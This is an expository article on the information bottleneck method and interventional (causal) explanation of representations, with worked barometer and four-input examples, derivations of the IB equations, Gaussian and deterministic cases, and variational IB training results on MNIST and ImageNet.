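# The information bottleneck and explanation by intervention: two ways to account for what a network or a brain represents

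## Information, representations, and the difference between observing and setting

The information bottleneck is a principle from information theory, the mathematical study of how much one quantity reveals about another. Under this principle, a good representation of an input, such as a photograph, keeps what helps to predict a target, such as the species of the animal in the photograph, and discards the rest. Naftali Tishby, Fernando Pereira and William Bialek proposed it at the end of the 1990s. Engineers have since trained neural networks with it, theorists have used it to explain why trained networks work, and neuroscientists have applied it to how neurons encode stimuli.

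Researchers in a different tradition explain networks and brains by interfering with them. They silence a group of cells, or overwrite the activity of one part of a network, and record what happens to the output. By contrast, measuring information requires only a record of which values occurred together. The two kinds of evidence can support different conclusions, as a toy example about the weather shows.

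### Entropy and mutual information

Suppose that air pressure, X, is high on half of all days and low on the other half. A barometer's reading, T, matches the pressure on 95% of days. Y is the weather that follows. Low pressure brings a storm 90% of the time, and high pressure brings fair weather 90% of the time. The barometer's errors are independent of the exceptions to this pattern.

Entropy measures how uncertain one is about a variable before looking at it. For a variable with finitely many values,

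H(X) = −Σ p(x) log₂ p(x),

where the sum runs over the possible values. With logarithms to base 2 the unit is the bit, and one bit is the uncertainty of a fair coin toss. The pressure has an entropy of 1 bit. So do the reading and the weather, since each of them also splits half and half. A lopsided variable has less: if one of two outcomes occurs 90% of the time, the entropy is only 0.469 bits, because a guess will usually be right.

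The conditional entropy H(Y|X) is the uncertainty about Y that remains, on average, once one has observed X. After a look at the pressure, the weather is a 90–10 affair whichever way the pressure stands, so H(Y|X) is 0.469 bits. Mutual information is the drop from the one figure to the other:

I(X;Y) = H(Y) − H(Y|X) = 1 − 0.469 = 0.531 bits.

The quantity is symmetric, so the weather reveals exactly as much about the pressure as the pressure does about the weather. It is zero only when the two variables are independent. An equivalent formula makes this visible, since it compares the joint distribution with the one that independence would produce:

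I(X;Y) = Σ p(x,y) log₂ [ p(x,y) / (p(x) p(y)) ].

The same arithmetic gives 0.714 bits of information between pressure and reading. The information between the reading and the weather depends on how often they agree, with a low reading on a stormy day or a high one on a fair day. They agree when both follow the pressure (0.95 × 0.90 = 0.855) or both depart from it (0.05 × 0.10 = 0.005), which together make up 86% of days. The 14% chance of error leaves 0.584 bits of uncertainty, so the reading carries I(T;Y) = 0.416 bits about the storm.

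These figures are averages over days, and they depend on both the barometer and the climate. The same barometer would carry no information in a place where the pressure never changed. Likewise, any figure for a network or a neuron depends on which inputs the experimenter chose to present and how often.

### Representations and what processing can do

The reading is a very simple representation of the pressure. In general, a representation T is any variable computed from X, possibly with noise, and the encoder is the rule p(t|x) that produces it. Here the encoder is the 95–5 rule. Because T is computed from X alone, it can be related to Y only through X. In symbols, p(t|x,y) = p(t|x), and three variables with this property form a Markov chain, Y–X–T.

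Many writers put arrows in the chain. For example, Schwartz-Ziv and Tishby (2017) write Y → X → T in *Opening the black box of Deep Neural Networks via Information*. These arrows mean only that T and Y are independent given X. In the barometer example, the arrow from Y to X does not mean that tomorrow's storm lowers today's pressure. This is easy to forget when causal arrows appear later.

In every such chain the data processing inequality holds:

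I(T;Y) ≤ I(X;Y).

Processing X cannot add information about Y. The information that X and T jointly carry about Y equals I(X;Y) plus whatever T adds once X is known. It also equals I(T;Y) plus whatever X adds once T is known. Because of the Markov chain, T adds nothing once X is known, so I(X;Y) = I(T;Y) + I(X;Y|T). The last term is never negative, so I(T;Y) cannot exceed I(X;Y). In the example, 0.531 = 0.416 + 0.115, so reading the faulty dial instead of the pressure itself loses 0.115 bits of information about Y.

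If the words "high" and "low" on the dial are swapped, reading and weather agree on 14% of days instead of 86%, and a visitor who relied on the dial without knowing of the swap would be wrong most of the time. The mutual information is still 0.416 bits, since anyone who learns of the swap can undo it. Mutual information stays the same under every invertible relabelling of either variable.

Statisticians call a summary S of X sufficient for Y when it keeps all the information X has about Y, so that I(S;Y) = I(X;Y). Xie's *Lecture 4*, from an information theory course at Duke University, uses the example of a bent coin whose chance of landing heads is unknown. An experimenter tosses it many times and records only the fraction of heads. This is enough for learning the coin's bias, because the order of heads and tails adds nothing. The full list of tosses is also sufficient, but it is wasteful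 because it includes the order.

A minimal sufficient statistic is the coarsest summary that is still sufficient. One can compute it from any other sufficient statistic, and it has the lowest mutual information with X of them all. For a finite set of inputs, one can construct it by grouping inputs that give the same probabilities for Y. If the pressure had a thousand possible values and only "high" or "low" mattered for predicting storms, this grouping would reduce the thousand values to two.

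With less tidy data the recipe may merge nothing, because each photograph may give slightly different probabilities. For finite inputs the recipe always gives an exact minimal sufficient statistic, though it may be no shorter than the input. Schwartz-Ziv and Tishby's claim that such statistics exist only for very special distributions is therefore too strong in the finite case. The information bottleneck lets T lose a little information about Y if that removes enough information about X.

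### A layer of a network as a random variable

An artificial neural network consists of units arranged in layers. In the simplest design, each unit computes a weighted sum of the previous layer's outputs and applies a fixed nonlinear function to it. Training adjusts the weights. A layer's activity on a given input is a list of numbers, one for each unit.

With the weights fixed and no added noise, the same input always produces the same list, so any randomness comes from the input. When inputs are drawn at random, the activity varies from draw to draw and has a probability distribution. Shwartz-Ziv and Tishby treat the whole layer as a single random variable T. They gave small networks inputs of 12 binary digits, which makes 4,096 equally likely patterns and an input entropy of 12 bits. They divided each unit's output range, from −1 to 1, into 30 equal intervals and recorded which combination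 of intervals each pattern produced.

A noiseless layer that assigns every pattern its own list of numbers preserves all 12 bits, even if the lists differ only in the ninth decimal place. Only rounding the numbers into intervals or adding noise can bring the figure below 12, and with rounding, the result depends on how wide the intervals are.

Their task also gives a concrete example of a minimal sufficient statistic. The 12 digits stood for points on a sphere, and the correct label depended only on features that survive rotating the sphere. Grouping patterns that rotate into one another reduces the 4,096 patterns to 64 groups. Identifying a group takes at most 6 bits, so a layer could discard at least half of the information about the input and still retain everything about the label.

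Each layer receives only the output of the previous one, so by the data processing inequality, information about the target can fall from layer to layer but never rise. A network therefore cannot succeed by creating information about the target. It can drop irrelevant detail and rearrange the rest into a form the last layer can use. Mutual information changes when detail is dropped but not when the rest is rearranged invertibly, so Shwartz-Ziv and Tishby treat two layers related by an invertible transformation as equivalent, even if their individual units encode quite different features.

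### Observing and setting

Everything so far can be worked out from a long enough record of pressures, barometer readings and storms. If someone opens the barometer and pushes the needle to "low", a storm becomes no more likely, but the definition of mutual information doesn't reflect this.

A causal graph has an arrow from each variable to those it directly affects, and it has no loops. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Models* (2018), an arrow from A to B means that changing A from outside would make a difference to B if all the other variables were held at some suitable values. In the barometer example, there are arrows from pressure to the reading and from pressure to the weather, but none between the reading and the weather.

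To intervene on a variable is to set its value from outside, overriding whatever normally determines it and leaving every other process alone. The computer scientist Judea Pearl's notation for this is do(X=x). On the graph, one erases the arrows that point into X and keeps those that point out of it. The two expressions that people most often confuse are then:

- p(y|x), the probability of y among the cases in which X happened to be x;
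- p(y|do(x)), the probability of y if someone set X to x.

The chance of a storm is 86% given a low barometer reading, but 50% after do(T = low), the same as before anyone touched the needle. Setting the needle by hand cuts the only connection between the reading and the weather, so the reading is no longer informative about storms or pressure. *Causal Campbell-Goodhart's law and Reinforcement Learning* (2020) describes a dog that can press a button to raise the reading, and likewise concludes that pressing it makes the barometer useless as an indicator of pressure.

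Observing a variable and setting it sometimes give the same probability for an outcome. If someone could set the pressure to low, a storm would be 90% likely, just as it is when low pressure is observed. The probabilities differ when the variable and the outcome share a common cause, or when the outcome influences the variable. *Epidemiology, genetic epidemiology and Mendelian randomisation* gives a medical example. Stained fingers predict lung cancer because smoking causes both, but cleaning the fingers does not reduce the risk. The do-expression describes the result of a randomised trial in which every participant complies.

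We can measure both halves of the example in bits. *The Causal Information Bottleneck and Optimal Causal Variable Abstractions* (Simoes, Dastani and van Ommen, 2024) uses causal information gain, which is the entropy of Y minus the average entropy of Y after someone sets the other variable. If the two settings are equally likely, the gain is 0.531 bits for the pressure and zero for the reading, although observing the reading gives 0.416 bits of information about Y.

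Some ways of changing a variable do not count as interventions on it. Suppose an experimenter lowers a barometer's reading by lowering the air pressure. The reading and the weather will now change together, and a careless observer could conclude that barometers cause storms. The philosopher Woodward (2007), in *Interventionist Theories of Causation in Psychological Perspective*, uses this case to argue that an intervention on X may affect Y only through X. He suggests setting the needle with a randomising device that is unconnected with the pressure. The same problem arises when experimenters study a unit in a network by showing the network a different picture, because the new picture changes other units too. They avoid it by acting on the unit directly, for instance by removing its contribution (ablation) or by copying in its activity from another input (activation patching).

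A larger logbook generally could not make up for the missing intervention. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy shows that when two variables are independent given a third, and every other pair remains dependent, three different causal graphs fit equally well. With the barometer's numbers filled in, the three graphs look like this.

| Causal graph | Chance of a storm on seeing a low reading | After setting the reading to low | After setting the pressure to low |
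|---|---|---|---|
| reading ← pressure → weather | 86% | 50% | 90% |
| reading → pressure → weather | 86% | 86% | 90% |
| reading ← pressure ← weather | 86% | 50% | 50% |

All three rows have the same joint distribution, so they have the same 0.416 bits and the same value for any other information measure computed from that distribution. The rows differ only in the columns about setting.

Background knowledge can narrow the choice. Pearl proved that the time order of the variables fixes the graph if there are no hidden common causes, the graph has no unnecessary arrows, and every combination of values has some chance of occurring. A noiseless network fails the last condition, because each input permits only one pattern of activity. Someone who has the graph can sometimes calculate the effect of an intervention from observations alone. Pearl's *The Do-Calculus Revisited* (2012) gives three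 rules for this, and if repeated use of them cannot remove the do-expression, no other method can calculate the effect from the graph and the observations.

An experimenter knows the wiring of an artificial network and can set any unit to any value. For a brain, both knowledge of the wiring and access to the neurons are incomplete. In either system, one can ask how much of the input an ideal observer could recover from T, and how the output would differ if a given part had taken another value. In the barometer example, the reading carries 0.416 bits of information about the storm, but setting it to another value would not change the storm.

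## The information bottleneck: keeping what predicts a target

A minimal sufficient statistic keeps all the information X contains about Y, and with realistic data it may discard almost nothing of X. Anyone who wants a shorter summary has to accept some loss and specify which losses matter. Rate-distortion theory, a part of information theory, already provided a method for this, and the information bottleneck grew out of a difficulty with it.

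### The distortion measure decides what counts

In rate-distortion theory, an engineer first picks a distortion function d(x,t), the cost of representing the input x by the code word t. For a photograph, the cost might be the squared error in brightness, averaged over the pixels. The theory then gives the lowest complexity at which the average distortion stays within a limit D:

R(D) = min I(X;T), over all encoders p(t|x) with average distortion at most D.

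In *The information bottleneck method*, Tishby, Pereira and Bialek (1999) objected that the distortion function has to come from outside the theory, and that choosing it determines which features of the input matter. Their main example is speech. The transcript of a recording has orders of magnitude less entropy than the sound wave, so a code that only had to preserve the words could be very short. If the distortion function compared sound waves, the code would also use bits for pitch and background noise. Nobody knows the right function for speech, because what a listener picks up depends on the auditory system and on the sounds heard early in life.

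The information bottleneck method replaces the distortion function with data. The data are the joint distribution p(x,y) of X and a second variable Y, and a feature of X matters to the extent that it helps predict Y. If X is a speech recording, the words matter when Y is the transcript, and the voice matters when Y is the speaker's identity. Someone still has to choose Y, but that is much easier than specifying how bad every possible error would be.

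The problem is then to choose an encoder p(t|x) that minimises

L = I(X;T) − β I(T;Y).

The first term is the complexity of the representation and the second is its relevance, weighted by β. A β of 3 means accepting up to 3 bits of complexity for one more bit of relevance. At β = 0 the best code gives every input the same value, and as β grows without limit the best code keeps all of I(X;Y). Relevance can never exceed complexity, so L is at least (1 − β) I(T;Y). This bound is never negative when β is at most 1, so no code can do better than one that carries no information, for which L = 0. Several of the works below multiply the complexity term instead, so their multiplier is the reciprocal of this β. The values here follow the formula above.

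### Four inputs and three ways to group them

Suppose X takes four equally likely values, for which the probability that Y = 1 is 0.9, 0.8, 0.2 and 0.1 respectively. An encoder could give each value its own code, merge the first two into one code and the last two into another, or give all four the same code.

| Code | Complexity (bits) | Relevance (bits) | L at β = 2 | L at β = 10 | L at β = 100 |
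|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One group | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Two groups | 1 | 0.390 | 0.220 | −2.902 | −38.016 |
| All four separate | 2 | 0.405 | 1.191 | −2.045 | −38.454 |

Two groups store half as much information as the full code and lose only 0.014 bits of relevance, because inputs with a 90% and an 80% chance of Y = 1 lead to nearly the same prediction. Using two groups is better than using one when β × 0.390 exceeds 1, so β must be above about 2.6. The full code is better than two groups only when β × 0.0144 exceeds 1, so β must be above about 70. Other hard groupings, such as pairing the 90% input with the 20% input, are worse.

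These are all hard codes, in which a given input always goes to the same group. The encoder p(t|x) may also be soft, for example sending an input to one group with probability 0.97 and to another with probability 0.03. Finding the best soft code takes some calculus.

### How the divergence emerges

Tishby and colleagues varied each entry of p(t|x) while keeping the probabilities for each x summed to 1. A small change in p(t|x) also shifts p(t) and p(y|t), but those indirect effects cancel to first order. At a minimum, therefore,

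log [ p(t|x) / p(t) ] = β Σ p(y|x) log [ p(y|t) / p(y) ] + c(x),

where the sum runs over the values of Y, and c(x) is a constant that makes the probabilities sum to 1. Next one subtracts β Σ p(y|x) log [ p(y|x) / p(y) ] from the right-hand side. This quantity does not depend on t, so c(x) can absorb the change. What remains next to β is minus the Kullback–Leibler divergence,

D[p(y|x) ‖ p(y|t)] = Σ p(y|x) log [ p(y|x) / p(y|t) ].

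The divergence measures the average penalty for predicting Y from the group's probabilities when the input's own probabilities are the right ones. It is zero when the two agree. Taking exponentials gives the first of three equations, and the other two follow from the rules of probability and the Markov chain Y–X–T:

1. p(t|x) = p(t) exp(−β D[p(y|x) ‖ p(y|t)]) / Z(x,β), where Z makes the probabilities sum to 1 and D is in natural-logarithm units;
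2. p(t) = Σ p(x) p(t|x), summed over x;
3. p(y|t) = Σ p(y|x) p(t|x) p(x) / p(t), summed over x.

The first equation has the same form as the solution of a rate-distortion problem, with the divergence in place of the distortion function d(x,t). The divergence follows from the requirement to preserve information about Y, not from a separate choice.

In the four-input example, the group that contains 0.9 and 0.8 predicts Y = 1 with probability 0.85. The divergence is 0.0157 bits for the first input and 0.0130 bits for the second. Their average, 0.0144 bits, is exactly the relevance that merging loses. For every code, the average divergence equals the lost relevance, I(X;Y) − I(T;Y), so minimising L is the same as minimising complexity plus β times the average divergence.

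The bottleneck still differs from the older theory, which fixes the distortion between an input and a code word before the search begins. In the bottleneck, the distortion depends on what each group predicts, which in turn depends on which inputs the encoder sends to that group. All three equations must hold at once, so they define the solution only implicitly.

A communication problem gives another reason for using the divergence. A sender sees X and transmits T to a receiver, who assigns probabilities to the possible values of Y. If the receiver gave probability q to the value that occurs, the loss is log(1/q). The lowest average loss the receiver can achieve is H(Y|T), so reducing it is equivalent to increasing I(T;Y). Zaidi, Estella Aguerri and Shamai (2020) describe this equivalence in detail in *On the Information Bottleneck Problems*. They say that intuition seems to have motivated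 the original use of mutual information, and that the link to this coding problem appeared later.

### Running the algorithm

To solve the equations, one guesses the groups' predictions and then applies the equations in turn, over and over:

1. Assign each input to the groups by equation 1, favouring groups whose predictions resemble its own.
2. Recompute each group's total probability by equation 2.
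3. Recompute each group's prediction by equation 3, as the weighted average over the inputs now assigned to it.

With β = 3, the four inputs can be assigned to two equally probable groups, starting from a weak guess that Y = 1 has probability 0.6 in the first group and 0.4 in the second. The input with p(Y=1|x) = 0.9 has a divergence of 0.226 nats from the first group and 0.551 from the second. Multiplying these by −3 and taking exponentials gives weights of 0.507 and 0.192, so this input goes to the first group with probability 0.726. The inputs with p(Y=1|x) = 0.8, 0.2 and 0.1 go there with probabilities 0.675, 0.325 and 0.274. Each group still has probability one half, so the first group's new prediction for Y = 1 is (0.726 × 0.9 + 0.675 × 0.8 + 0.325 × 0.2 + 0.274 × 0.1) / 2 = 0.643.

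Further rounds give 0.694, 0.745, 0.784 and 0.806, and the sequence settles at 0.822. By then, the 0.9 input goes to the first group with probability 0.975, and the 0.8 input, the less typical of the two, with probability 0.940.

The following table compares the codes that the iteration reaches at several values of β with the best hard grouping.

| β | Best hard grouping and its L | Soft code: complexity (bits) | Soft code: relevance (bits) | Soft code: L |
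|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 | one group, 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 2.5 | one group, 0 | 0.542 | 0.247 | −0.075 |
| 3 | two groups, −0.170 | 0.753 | 0.325 | −0.221 |
| 5 | two groups, −0.951 | 0.969 | 0.385 | −0.956 |
| 10 | two groups, −2.902 | 1.000 | 0.390 | −2.902 |

At β = 2.5, a soft code keeps enough information about the target to justify the bits it uses, but no hard grouping does. The soft code's advantage is largest at low β and has almost gone by β = 10, where it puts the 0.8 input in the wrong group about 3 times in 100,000. The advantage never vanishes completely in this example, because every divergence is finite and equation 1 therefore gives each input some chance of landing in every group in use.

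Soft coding is also better than using a hard code only part of the time. A code that reports the hard group on 75.3% of occasions and sends a blank otherwise has the same complexity as the soft code at β = 3, but it keeps only 0.294 bits of relevance, while the soft code keeps 0.325. The soft code loses information mainly about the inputs whose group matters less.

The iteration converges because each of its three steps minimises the same quantity, complexity plus β times the average divergence, over one set of probabilities while holding the other two fixed. No step can increase this quantity, and it cannot fall below zero. The quantity is convex (bowl-shaped) in each set of probabilities separately but not in all three together, so Tishby and colleagues proved that the iteration converges but not that the solution is unique. The Blahut–Arimoto algorithm, the corresponding procedure for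 rate-distortion problems with fixed code words, reaches a unique minimum.

In the example, if both groups start with a prediction of exactly 0.5, every input is equally far from both, so the assignments stay at one half and nothing changes. L stays at 0, although it could reach −0.221 at β = 3. Zaidi and colleagues warn that the iteration may reach only a local optimum. Trying several random starts helps, and so does following the solution while slowly raising β, a procedure called deterministic annealing. The user must also decide how many groups to allow. According to Zaidi and colleagues, T needs at most one more value than X has.

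The method also assumes that p(x,y) is known. One can write this distribution down for four inputs but not for photographs, so for photographs researchers train neural networks on approximations to L.

### The information curve and the splitting of groups

Each encoder is a point in the information plane, which has complexity on the horizontal axis and relevance on the vertical axis. The information curve is the upper edge of the region that encoders can reach. The curve never falls, and it is concave, so each further bit of complexity adds at most as much relevance as the one before.

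Lines of equal L in this plane have slope 1/β. The best code for a given β lies where one of these lines just touches the curve, so the curve's slope there is also 1/β. In the table above, relevance rises by 0.078 bits and complexity by 0.212 bits between β = 2.5 and β = 3. This gives a slope of 0.37, which is between 1/3 (0.33) and 1/2.5 (0.40), as expected.

Complexity here is an average, and no one can send a single input in 0.753 bits. Pichler and Koliander (2018), in *Information Bottleneck on General Alphabets*, prove a coding theorem that gives the figure a practical meaning. If complexity is counted in bits sent per input, one can get as close as one likes to any point on the curve by encoding a long enough run of inputs together, and no scheme can get beyond the curve. Earlier authors had proved this for discrete variables, and the 2018 proof also covers continuous ones.

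The barometer from the previous section lies on the information curve for pressure and weather. For two evenly split binary variables like these, Zaidi and colleagues give a closed-form solution in which the best representation is a copy of X that is wrong with some fixed probability. The barometer's reading is such a copy of the pressure. It stores 0.714 bits about the pressure and 0.416 bits about the weather, and no other instrument that stores the same amount about the pressure can keep more about the weather. This makes it the best choice when β is about 2.03. Pushing the needle has no effect on the weather, so a representation can be optimal in this sense without having any effect on what it predicts.

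As β rises, the number of distinct groups increases at critical values. Below the first critical value, all groups collapse into one. In the four-input example, suppose one group's prediction is slightly above 0.5 and the other's slightly below. To a linear approximation, each round of the algorithm multiplies this small gap by β/2. The gap shrinks when β is below 2 and grows when it is above, so the first split comes at β = 2. With hard codes, the same split came at β = 2.6.

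The next split happens only above about β = 50, because the two inputs in each group predict Y so similarly. With hard codes, the threshold was 70. Between β = 2 and β = 50, two groups are enough, and raising β only sharpens the boundary between them. The splits therefore form a hierarchy in which the distinctions that matter most for Y appear first. Tishby and colleagues compared the splits to phase transitions in physics, such as the one at which a metal becomes magnetic as it cools.

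They also wrote that the curves have infinite slope at the origin. This cannot be right, because relevance never exceeds complexity, so the slope there is at most 1. In the four-input example it is 1/2, the reciprocal of the first critical β.

### Gaussian variables

For most continuous variables nobody can solve the equations exactly. An exception is the case in which X and Y are lists of numbers with a joint Gaussian (bell-shaped) distribution. Chechik, Globerson and colleagues (2005), in *Information Bottleneck for Gaussian Variables*, derived the full solution. The best representation has the form

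T = AX + noise,

where A is a matrix and the noise is Gaussian and independent of X. The noise is necessary because an exact copy of a continuous variable would have infinite mutual information with it.

The rows of A point along particular directions in X, the left eigenvectors of the matrix Σ(x|y) Σ(x)⁻¹. Here Σ(x) describes how the components of X vary together, and Σ(x|y) describes how much they still vary once Y is known. Each direction has an eigenvalue λ between 0 and 1, which is the share of the variation along it that knowing Y leaves unexplained. A direction with λ = 0.1 is closely tied to Y, and one with λ = 1 has nothing to do with it. A direction enters the representation only when β exceeds

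β_c = 1 / (1 − λ).

Chechik and colleagues plot an information curve for eigenvalues of 0.1, 0.5, 0.7 and 0.9. According to the formula, the corresponding directions enter the representation at β of about 1.1, 2, 3.3 and 10. In another of their examples, the only useful direction has λ = 0.95, so its threshold is β = 20. At β = 15, the best A is zero, so T is pure noise. At β = 100, the best A is nonzero, and reversing its sign gives an equally good solution.

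Each direction enters with zero weight at its threshold and gains weight as β increases, so the number of dimensions jumps while both information quantities change smoothly. The information curve has a separate piece for each number of dimensions, and the pieces join without a kink. The curve's slope at the origin is 1 minus the smallest λ.

If X and Y are single numbers whose squared correlation is 0.5, then λ = 0.5, and T carries nothing until β passes 2. Above this value,

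I(X;T) = ½ log₂ [ (β − 1)(1 − λ) / λ ],

I(T;Y) = I(X;T) − ½ log₂ [ β(1 − λ) ].

At β = 5 the representation stores 1 bit and keeps 0.339 of the 0.5 bits that X provides about Y. The threshold is 2, as in the four-input example, for a related reason. The squared correlation between Y and p(Y=1|x), the best numerical score one can compute from X, is 0.5 there too.

Statisticians had long known these directions from canonical correlation analysis, which looks for the combinations of X and of Y that correlate most strongly. Statisticians usually use a significance test to choose how many of these directions to keep, whereas in the bottleneck β determines both how many to keep and how much weight each one gets. This matters when bandwidth is scarce, as in the networks of small sensors that Chechik and colleagues mention, which measure temperature or chemical concentrations and can send only a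 few bits.

Real data are seldom Gaussian. *Gaussian Lower Bound for the Information Bottleneck Limit* (Painsky and Tishby, 2017) transforms arbitrary data to bring out their most Gaussian part, then applies the closed form to that part. This gives a lower bound on the true information curve. *Generalized Information Bottleneck for Gaussian Variables* (Ngampruetikorn and Schwab, 2023) keeps the Gaussian assumption but replaces mutual information in the objective with two other families of dependence measure. The best representations generally change, but the critical values of β do not.

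*Causally-Aware Information Bottleneck for Domain Adaptation* (2026) still uses the solution in this form, with β as a cut-off on the squared correlations. It also shows that, for linear Gaussian data, the encoder loses nothing if its input is limited to the target's Markov blanket, the set of variables that, once known, makes all the others uninformative about the target.

### When the input fixes the target

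In both the four-input example and the Gaussian case, Y remains partly uncertain even when X is known. But in many classification problems X determines Y, so Y = f(X) for some function f. For example, a photograph of a handwritten 7 has the label 7. Even if human labellers would disagree about an image, it normally appears only once in the training data, with one label, so the data look deterministic. *Caveats for information bottleneck in deterministic scenarios* (Kolchinsky, Tracey and Van Kuyk, 2018) shows that the method runs into problems when Y is a function of X.

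The trouble starts with the shape of the information curve. Relevance can never exceed complexity or H(Y), and when Y = f(X), some codes reach these limits. Consider a code that reports the correct label with probability α and sends a blank otherwise. Everything it stores about X is also information about Y, so its complexity and relevance both equal α H(Y). As α increases from 0 to 1, the code traces a straight line of slope 1 from the origin to the point where both equal H(Y). Beyond that point the curve is flat, because there is nothing more to learn about Y.

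Varying β traces out a curve only if the curve's slope changes along its length. Here the slope is 1 everywhere before the corner and 0 after. For every finite β above 1, L is at least (1 − β) H(Y), and copying the label reaches this minimum. For every β below 1, the empty code is best. At β = 1, every point on the sloping line ties, so no value of β picks out a code halfway along. If the four inputs had label probabilities of 1, 1, 0 and 0, the two-group code would minimize L at both β = 1.1 and β = 1,000.

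Kolchinsky and colleagues tested this on MNIST, a standard collection of handwritten digits with 60,000 training images. They trained a network whose bottleneck consisted of two units with added noise, made 20 runs for each value of β, and kept the best. For every β, the trained networks ended up close to one of three points in the information plane. With no pressure to compress, the network stored about 11.5 bits per image. With moderate pressure, it stored about 3.3 bits, which is just the identity of the digit. With strong pressure, it stored nothing. This collapse came at β ≈ 2.2 instead of the predicted 1, and they attributed the difference to practical details of the optimisation.

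The problem remains when the labels have a little noise. If Y is within a small ε of being a function of X, the best codes for all β stay close to the corner, within a distance of the order of −ε log ε. For ε = 0.01, −ε log ε is 0.066 bits. The four-input example does not have this problem because its noise is large.

Their repair is to square the complexity term and minimise

I(X;T)² − β I(T;Y).

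On the sloping line, where relevance equals complexity, this expression is lowest when I(X;T) = β/2, so each β selects a different point up to the corner. On MNIST, lowering β from 20 to 5, 2 and 0.5 reduced the number of clusters from 10 to 6, 3 and 1. Kolchinsky (2024), in *Partial information decomposition*, recommends a squared or an exponential version whenever the curve has straight stretches. On a strictly concave curve, varying β in the original objective already gives every point.

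The squared objective recovers the curve, but the codes along it may be of little interest. Ideally, a compressed code for pictures of dogs and crockery would merge border collies with golden retrievers before merging either with teapots. When each image determines its label, neither objective favours such a code. A code that names the correct label part of the time and otherwise sends a blank scores just as well on both. In one MNIST run with three clusters, the network gave 1 and 7 a cluster each and put the other eight digits in the third. Other runs with the same β grouped the digits differently.

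This happens because the divergence compares only predictions about Y. In the four-input example, the 0.9 and 0.8 inputs belonged together because they gave similar predictions. Two images whose labels are certain and different give predictions that do not overlap, whether the labels are two breeds of dog or a dog and a teapot. The joint distribution then has no information about which classes resemble each other, so a preference for sensible groupings has to come from another source, such as a separate measure of similarity. This brings back part of the choice that the second variable was meant to replace.

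If a network classifies every training image correctly, its last layer must contain all of H(Y), and by the data processing inequality every earlier layer must contain it too. All the layers therefore have the same relevance on those images, though they can differ in how much they store about the input. This rules out, for those images, the tradeoff Shwartz-Ziv and Tishby had proposed, in which successive layers give up relevance in exchange for lower complexity. They had demonstrated that tradeoff on a task with noisy labels.

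## Training a network with the bottleneck as its objective

The algorithm that solves the bottleneck equations sums over every possible input in each round. This is easy with four inputs, but the number of possible 28-by-28-pixel greyscale images with 256 brightness levels has nearly 1,900 digits. A training set contains only tens of thousands of these images.

A neural network can still act as the encoder, since it can compute p(t|x) for any one image. But the two information terms also depend on p(t) and p(y|t), which average over all images. For continuous inputs, these averages are integrals that can't be evaluated in general, except in the jointly Gaussian case. In *Deep Variational Information Bottleneck*, Alemi, Fischer and colleagues (2016) replace each unknown distribution with an approximation, so that the estimated objective always errs in the same direction. Training then improves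 the approximations together with the encoder. They call this method the variational information bottleneck.

### Two bounds and a loss

The guess for p(y|t) is a decoder q(y|t), a second network that receives T and outputs a probability for each label. Write E for an average over the data and the encoder's noise. The decoder's average loss is

E[−log q(y|t)] = H(Y|T) + E D[p(y|t) ‖ q(y|t)].

The divergence is never negative, so the loss is at least H(Y|T). Since I(T;Y) = H(Y) − H(Y|T), it follows that

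I(T;Y) ≥ H(Y) + E[log q(y|t)].

The guess for p(t) is a reference distribution r(t), usually a Gaussian with mean 0 and variance 1 for each unit. The encoder's average divergence from it is

E D[p(t|x) ‖ r(t)] = I(X;T) + D[p(t) ‖ r(t)],

which is at least I(X;T).

The two-group code from the four-input example shows how large the errors can be. Its complexity is 1 bit and its relevance is 0.390 bits. If the reference distribution gives the groups probabilities of 0.8 and 0.2 instead of one half each, the upper bound on complexity is 1.322 bits. If the decoder predicts the likelier label with probability 0.7 instead of 0.85, the lower bound on relevance is 0.302 bits. At β = 3, L is −0.170. The bound on L would equal this value if the reference distribution and the decoder's probabilities were both correct, but with these errors it is 0.416.

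Putting the bounds together, and using N training examples in place of the unknown p(x,y), gives the loss

J = (1/N) Σ { D[p(t|xᵢ) ‖ r(t)] − β E[log q(yᵢ|t)] },

where the sum runs over the examples and the remaining average is over the encoder's noise. The omitted term, −βH(Y), does not depend on the network.

The decoder receives only T. *On the Difference Between the Information Bottleneck and the Deep Information Bottleneck* (2019) points out that this adds a second Markov chain, X–T–Y, to the chain Y–X–T that the original method assumes. In the second chain, the input is related to the label only through T.

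### Training with sampled noise

For each image, the encoder outputs a mean μ and a spread σ for every unit of T. If r is the standard Gaussian, a unit's divergence has the closed form

½(μ² + σ² − 1 − ln σ²) nats.

A unit with μ = 0 and σ = 1 for every image adds nothing to the penalty and carries no information about the image. A unit with μ = 1 and σ = 0.1 for a particular image adds 3.3 bits to the penalty for that image.

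The decoder's loss depends on a random draw of T, and training needs to know how that loss would change if the weights changed. The solution is to draw a number ε from a standard Gaussian and set t = μ(x) + σ(x)ε. The randomness now comes from ε, which does not depend on the weights, so the usual calculus applies to μ and σ. Each training step goes as follows:

1. Run the encoder on a batch of images to get their means and spreads.
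2. Draw ε and compute t for each image.
3. Run the decoder on t, and add β times its loss to the divergence.
4. Adjust the weights of both networks to lower the total.

One draw per image is enough for an unbiased estimate of the gradient.

Papers differ in which term β multiplies. *Deep Variational Multivariate Information Bottleneck* (2023) applies it to the relevance term, as in the formula above. Alemi and colleagues, like many later authors, apply it to the compression term, so a large β in their work means strong compression. Their β of 0.001 corresponds to 1,000 in the notation used here, and their results below use the converted values.

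### The first results

Alemi and colleagues tested the method on the MNIST digits with 256 bottleneck units. A plain network misclassified 1.38% of the 10,000 test images, and one trained with dropout, which switches off random units during training, misclassified 1.34%. With the bottleneck loss at β = 1,000, the error was 1.13%. Another group had already reached 1.17% with a penalty on overconfident predictions. The two results differ by only four images, and Alemi and colleagues did not claim a record.

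The best networks stored between 10 and 100 bits per image, according to the upper bound. Identifying one of ten digits takes only 3.3 bits, so these networks compressed the images mildly and stayed well short of a minimal sufficient statistic. The error rose steeply when β fell below about 100.

The experiment on ImageNet, a collection of about a million photographs in 1,000 classes, started from the features of an existing network with 80.4% accuracy. A new classifier trained on those features with β = 100 reached 80.12% while storing about 45 bits per image. The same design without a compression penalty stored over 10,000 bits per image and reached 78.87%, and a noiseless version reached 78.75%. The penalty improved accuracy, but none of the new classifiers matched the original network.

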